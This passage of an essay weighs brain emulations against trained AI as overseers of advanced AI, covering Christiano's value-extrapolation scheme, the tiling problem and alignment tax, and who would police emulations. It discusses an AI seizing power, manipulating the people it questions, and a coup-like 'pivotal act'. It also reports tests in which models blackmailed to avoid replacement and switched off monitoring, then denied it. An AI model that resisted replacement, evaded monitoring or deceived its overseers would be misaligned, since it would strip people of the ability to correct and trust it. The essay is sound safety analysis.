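They then define T, an ideal computer with unlimited memory and speed. A textbook description of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, would be enough. The definition connects H to T as if Halina were sitting at a keyboard. In this imaginary situation, she can program a pleasant house and garden for herself, copy herself, create colleagues, simulate worlds and think for as long as she likes. When she has finished, she outputs a single number, U.

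The planner's only goal is to make U as high as possible. Halina can use U to control the planner because she can calculate it in any way she chooses, including by simulating the planner and looking at what it did. If she wanted the planner to cure patients and never lie to them, she would give U a high value only if it did both.

The planner never runs any of this simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post on how to give AI human values, compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That number is easy to define, and although nobody could count that many primes, mathematicians can estimate it very closely with the prime number theorem. Similarly, the planner might be confident that Halina would give torture a low score without simulating even her first hour at the keyboard.

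So the scheme needs data that uniquely identify one person's mind, and an AI that can reason reliably about what that person would conclude. No one has to run an emulation or understand how neurons learn.

### Where the definition could fail

The AI might not be able to do that reasoning. Christiano expected it to manage whatever people can manage, if necessary by asking them. A reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* answered with a thought experiment in which Halina's brain data in the definition is replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies a file but can't in practice be turned back into it. The definition still identifies Halina, because an unlimited search would find the file that matches the code. People also still know that she would hate torture. But a planner that had only the definition could learn nothing about her, so an exact definition of someone's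 values can be useless as guidance.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, warns that an advanced AI that asks people questions could get the answers it wanted by choosing whom to ask, asking when they were tired, or using leading examples. Christiano's planner would have less reason to do this than one that took orders from a running emulation. The definition already fixes U, so an answer from Tomas or a nurse is only evidence about U, and corrupting that evidence would make the planner's own estimate of U less accurate. A planner that had to follow whatever instructions Halina's emulation gave each morning would gain a lot by influencing those instructions.

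Several readers worried that the planner might seize computers and power before it had worked out much about U, since these would help it towards almost any goal. It might learn only later that Halina would have been appalled. Another reader replied that an AI clever enough to take over the world could also infer that it should avoid hurting anyone on the way. The planner does seem likely to infer that it shouldn't kill people, but it's less clear that it would infer in time how much Halina cared about elections.

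The definition might also pick out the wrong thing. In *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), Christiano discusses definitions that use the shortest program reproducing a person's behaviour. If the universe follows simple laws, that program may describe the whole universe and give the AI no information about the person in particular. If a far more powerful agent were simulating her, the definition could give that agent influence over the result.

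Small errors in the model of Halina may matter less than they seem to. In *Human minds are fragile*, Christiano argues that if a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions, observations of the person will quickly rule it out. This argument applies to errors that show up while she is being observed. But an error in modeling how she learns might not show up for years, and the imaginary Halina may think for centuries.

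She might also think badly in such strange conditions. One reader imagined her becoming resentful or mentally ill, and another expected her to lose herself in pleasure and put off the question forever. Christiano replied that she could create company and good surroundings before starting work. A critic thought it would be too much for one person to organize a society and keep its values, and her own, from drifting.

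More specifically, Tomas has reason to worry that Halina, if she was even moderately selfish, could direct the planner to serve her and her simulated companions instead of biological humans. She would soon realize that she was in a hypothetical situation, and Christiano admitted that in her place he would change his mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. Tomas would have no vote, court or off switch to use against her decision, because it would never take place anywhere he could reach.

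*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the mathematics involves moral choices that look technical. Hunger makes people less generous and less clear-headed, so the technicians might leave it out of the model. But having been hungry is also part of why people sympathize with the hungry. The technicians would also have to decide whom to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long, and each decision could change the answer. If U were slightly wrong, a powerful planner maximizing it could produce a world very different from the one Halina wanted.

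*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal leaves all the hard work to simulated people. It recommends that researchers instead identify how human brains make decisions, improve that procedure by its own standards, and give the result to an AI. This would avoid depending on Halina's state of mind after several centuries, but researchers would have to solve problems in neuroscience and philosophy that the original proposal was meant to postpone.

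Christiano later moved towards a version that relies on people living in the real world, under an AI's protection, to say what they want their own future to be like. He thought such people would be easier for an AI to predict and less likely to reach strange conclusions. He also saw a new problem: people might approve of whatever future they found themselves in, because they would not exist in a different one.

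### Keeping up with minds that aren't human

Emulations could instead try to become as capable as the AI they oversee. Wyeth points out that an emulation with more computing power can think for longer, and he thinks this would make a modest and safe form of superintelligence possible. But he expects emulations to use that power less efficiently than AI trained purely for results. Researchers call performance lost for the sake of safety an alignment tax.

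Suppose emulations need k times as much computing power as trained AI to do the same work. To do at least half of all the thinking, they need a share of the world's computers of

k/(k + 1)

If k is 4, emulations would need 80% of all computers, which might be possible if people trusted them much more. The 2026 cost estimates suggest that the computers needed for one emulation could run at least 1,250 copies of a leading AI model. If each copy did as much work as the emulation, emulations would need at least 99.92% of all computers. Wyeth suspects that k would keep growing, because human brains aren't built to improve themselves quickly.

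To stop k growing, emulations would have to redesign their own minds. Wyeth calls the difficulty with this the tiling problem. An agent that builds a smarter successor wants to be sure that the successor shares its goals and will build the next one just as carefully, but it can't predict in detail what something smarter will do. If each redesign has a 99% chance of preserving Halina's values, they have only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred redesigns. For a 90% chance, the risk of failure in each redesign could be no more than about 1 in 950.

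Djbinder's 2026 memo is pessimistic about making emulations much smarter. Small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and this would be a far bigger change. It would probably also be harder to interpret than a change to a trained AI, because the AI's makers chose its structure.

A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests that competition would work against anyone who was careful, and asks which of two organizations would win. Organization A uses only uploaded humans. Organization B gives up any likeness to a human brain in return for intelligence. Its minds can hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a person. They can also split into several minds and merge again, do advanced mathematics by intuition, and write complicated software in one attempt.

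B could also start from an emulation instead of trained AI and edit it until nothing recognizable was left, so a rule that allowed only emulations would have to specify how much editing was too much.

Wyeth sees several ways for A to win.

| Wyeth's reply | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Regulators close B down for reckless modification | A workable test for human-like minds, and inspectors wherever there are enough chips |
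| Emulations learn to improve themselves at almost no extra cost, and A starts modestly ahead | A solution to the tiling problem before B's minds overtake them |
| Companies lose most of their power, and smarter emulations coordinate | Safe enhancement first, then agreement among emulations with different owners |
| A small team of early emulations carries out a "pivotal act", a single step that ends the danger | Enough power to stop every rival, and the restraint to give it up afterwards |

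Regulation, the most familiar of these, could work against a company but would be much harder if B were a powerful state, because no regulator has authority over one. A treaty might still hold as long as minds like B's needed large, conspicuous data centres.

The pivotal act needs the least cooperation, but Tomas would find it hard to tell from a coup. A few unelected emulations would have overruled every government on Earth, and he would depend on their willingness to stop there.

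Wyeth says that "this is something our emulations can figure out". They might, but he recognizes that they would need time before B's minds became too strong. If people can pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research, emulations can work on the tiling problem at their own pace, which he imagines being a hundred times faster than people work now. If people can't, emulations have to learn to improve themselves during a race, which he expects to be very hard.

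### Which would be easier to trust?

Trained AI will probably be available first and cost far less, so a government would need a good reason to trust emulations more. One reason is that people have thousands of years of experience with human minds. Voters, judges and managers know what ambition, guilt and exhaustion look like, so they would have some idea what to watch for in Halina's emulation. Her record from before the scan also shows how she treated people over several decades, when she had no idea that anyone would use it to decide whether to emulate her.

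Wyeth gives a more ambitious reason, which he calls upload necessity. He thinks it would be very difficult to build anything smarter than a person and loyal to her without building it around an emulation of her. Suppose an AI learns what Halina wants by watching her. To predict her wishes in new situations, it needs an increasingly detailed model of her, until the model is effectively an emulation. If he is right, training a trustworthy AI would also mean effectively emulating a person.

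His evidence is mostly that he has never seen another convincing plan, although many clever people have looked for one. Wei Dai objected that the claim depends on a disputed view of what values are. On some other views, a person might be bad at working out what she ought to want, and an emulation of her would have the same limits. A government could also settle for much less than perfect loyalty, such as an AI that runs hospitals well and stops when told to.

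Djbinder doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than a trained AI. Researchers can already see much more of what happens inside language models than inside brains, and by the time emulation is possible they will have spent far more effort on shaping and testing AI. Models trained on human writing also learn a great deal about human values. Even a perfect emulation would face circumstances no human has ever faced, and an imperfect one might behave as if drunk or insane.

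Part of this advantage comes from researchers' practice with trained AI. An emulation is software too, so researchers could record every simulated neuron, but they would lack years of experience in interpreting the recordings. Another part comes from the cost of testing. A thousand one-hour tests would cost about $40 million with an early emulation and about $32,000 with an AI model that runs on 16 chips. Shulman suggested testing emulations exhaustively in staged situations, but developers can test trained AI this way much more cheaply, and probably with less risk of wronging anyone.

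All that testing doesn't guarantee that trained AI is reliable. The leading models of 2026 do roughly what their developers intend in most ordinary work. But in staged tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. In tests that the safety evaluator Apollo Research published in December 2024, some models switched off a monitoring mechanism that stood in the way of their goal, and one often denied it when questioned. Both sets of tests used contrived situations and models that are now old, so they don't show how often the planner would misbehave. But leaving its safeguards alone is a minimum requirement for the planner, and Apollo's tests show that an AI can disable its own without being asked to.

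The hardest step is moving an AI from tests to real power. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes this as getting the AI to follow instructions where failure would be harmless, then ensuring that it also does so where failure would be a disaster. Good behaviour in the harmless cases provides little evidence if the AI is only pretending. The essay considers three ways to detect this: building agents from parts whose work people can follow, learning to understand what happens inside a neural network, and replacing neural networks with something more transparent.

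Halina's emulation could pretend as well, and nobody could safely test it with unlimited power either. Her earlier life makes pretence less likely, but only if the emulation is faithful to her. On present evidence, a government that needed an overseer soon would do better with several different trained models and human officials to check them. Emulation would become the better choice if trained models kept tampering with their safeguards and scientists could show that a copy stayed faithful for years.

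### Who would police the emulations?

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that aligned AI is the only solution to the problem of uploading. He is replying to people on LessWrong who have suggested the reverse, that uploading is the only solution to the problem of aligning AI. He expects enhanced emulations to compete with one another as well as with biological humans, so being an emulation might not protect anyone. For example, someone who uploaded early and raised their IQ to 1,000 would still be helpless against a person with Stalin's morals who had reached 10,000, though the numbers aren't meant literally. Dearnaley considers uploading without aligned AI more dangerous than AI without uploading.

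His remedy is a legal system run by well-aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest emulation, so that it could catch and restrain any emulation that abused its abilities. He doesn't think people could make emulations safe enough to do without such a system. Giving an emulation the selflessness of a well-aligned AI would be technically harder than building the AI, and every emulation would also have to agree to the change.

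A commenter suggested an exception. If researchers were stuck on alignment and only fallible human enforcement was preventing a rogue AI, they could edit, monitor and control an emulation, with complete access to its brain and a good deal of neuroscience to start from. The commenter called this dystopian but would accept it if humanity's survival were at stake. The researchers would be doing to Halina what Bradley and Saad's fictional company did to Emma. They would also need to know which edits made her safer, so they would face the alignment problem again in a mind they understood less well.

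Dearnaley's argument is strongest for emulations that can enhance themselves. A few dozen slow, unenhanced ones would not require a superintelligent police force, because human inspectors could find their data centres and cut the power. Inspectors would no longer be enough if emulations multiplied or became much smarter, as they would have to do to keep up with advanced AI.

If a government had AI good enough to police enhanced emulations, it would no longer need emulations to keep AI safe. It might still allow them for people who wanted to go on living after their bodies failed. But trained AI would then protect Halina's emulation as it would any citizen, and her emulation would no longer be responsible for protecting Tomas from AI.

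Putting emulations in charge also depends on having trustworthy AI before the first emulation exists, because advanced AI would probably have to do most of the neuroscience. An untrustworthy AI could build an emulation that served the AI's own purposes.

People could guard against some of this without trusting the AI very far. If it secretly miswired one neuron in a thousand and experts rechecked 5,000 neurons at random, they would have about a 0.7% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of missing every altered one. At three and a half hours per neuron, the work would take thirty people a few months. But checking a sample of the wiring wouldn't reveal a false learning rule, which would affect every neuron but might take years to change how the emulation behaved. To verify the learning rule, people would need an AI they could trust, or enough understanding to check the rule themselves.

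Trained AI doesn't depend on emulation in the same way. Biological humans can test, supervise and correct it, as they do now, and emulations would mostly add more hours of that work. A trustworthy AI requires something like an emulation first only if Wyeth is right about upload necessity. In that case, neither project could finish before the other, so they would have to advance together. Each AI would need to be just reliable enough to help build a better emulation, and each emulation just able enough to check the next AI. Meanwhile, everyone else who could build a stronger AI would have to agree to wait.
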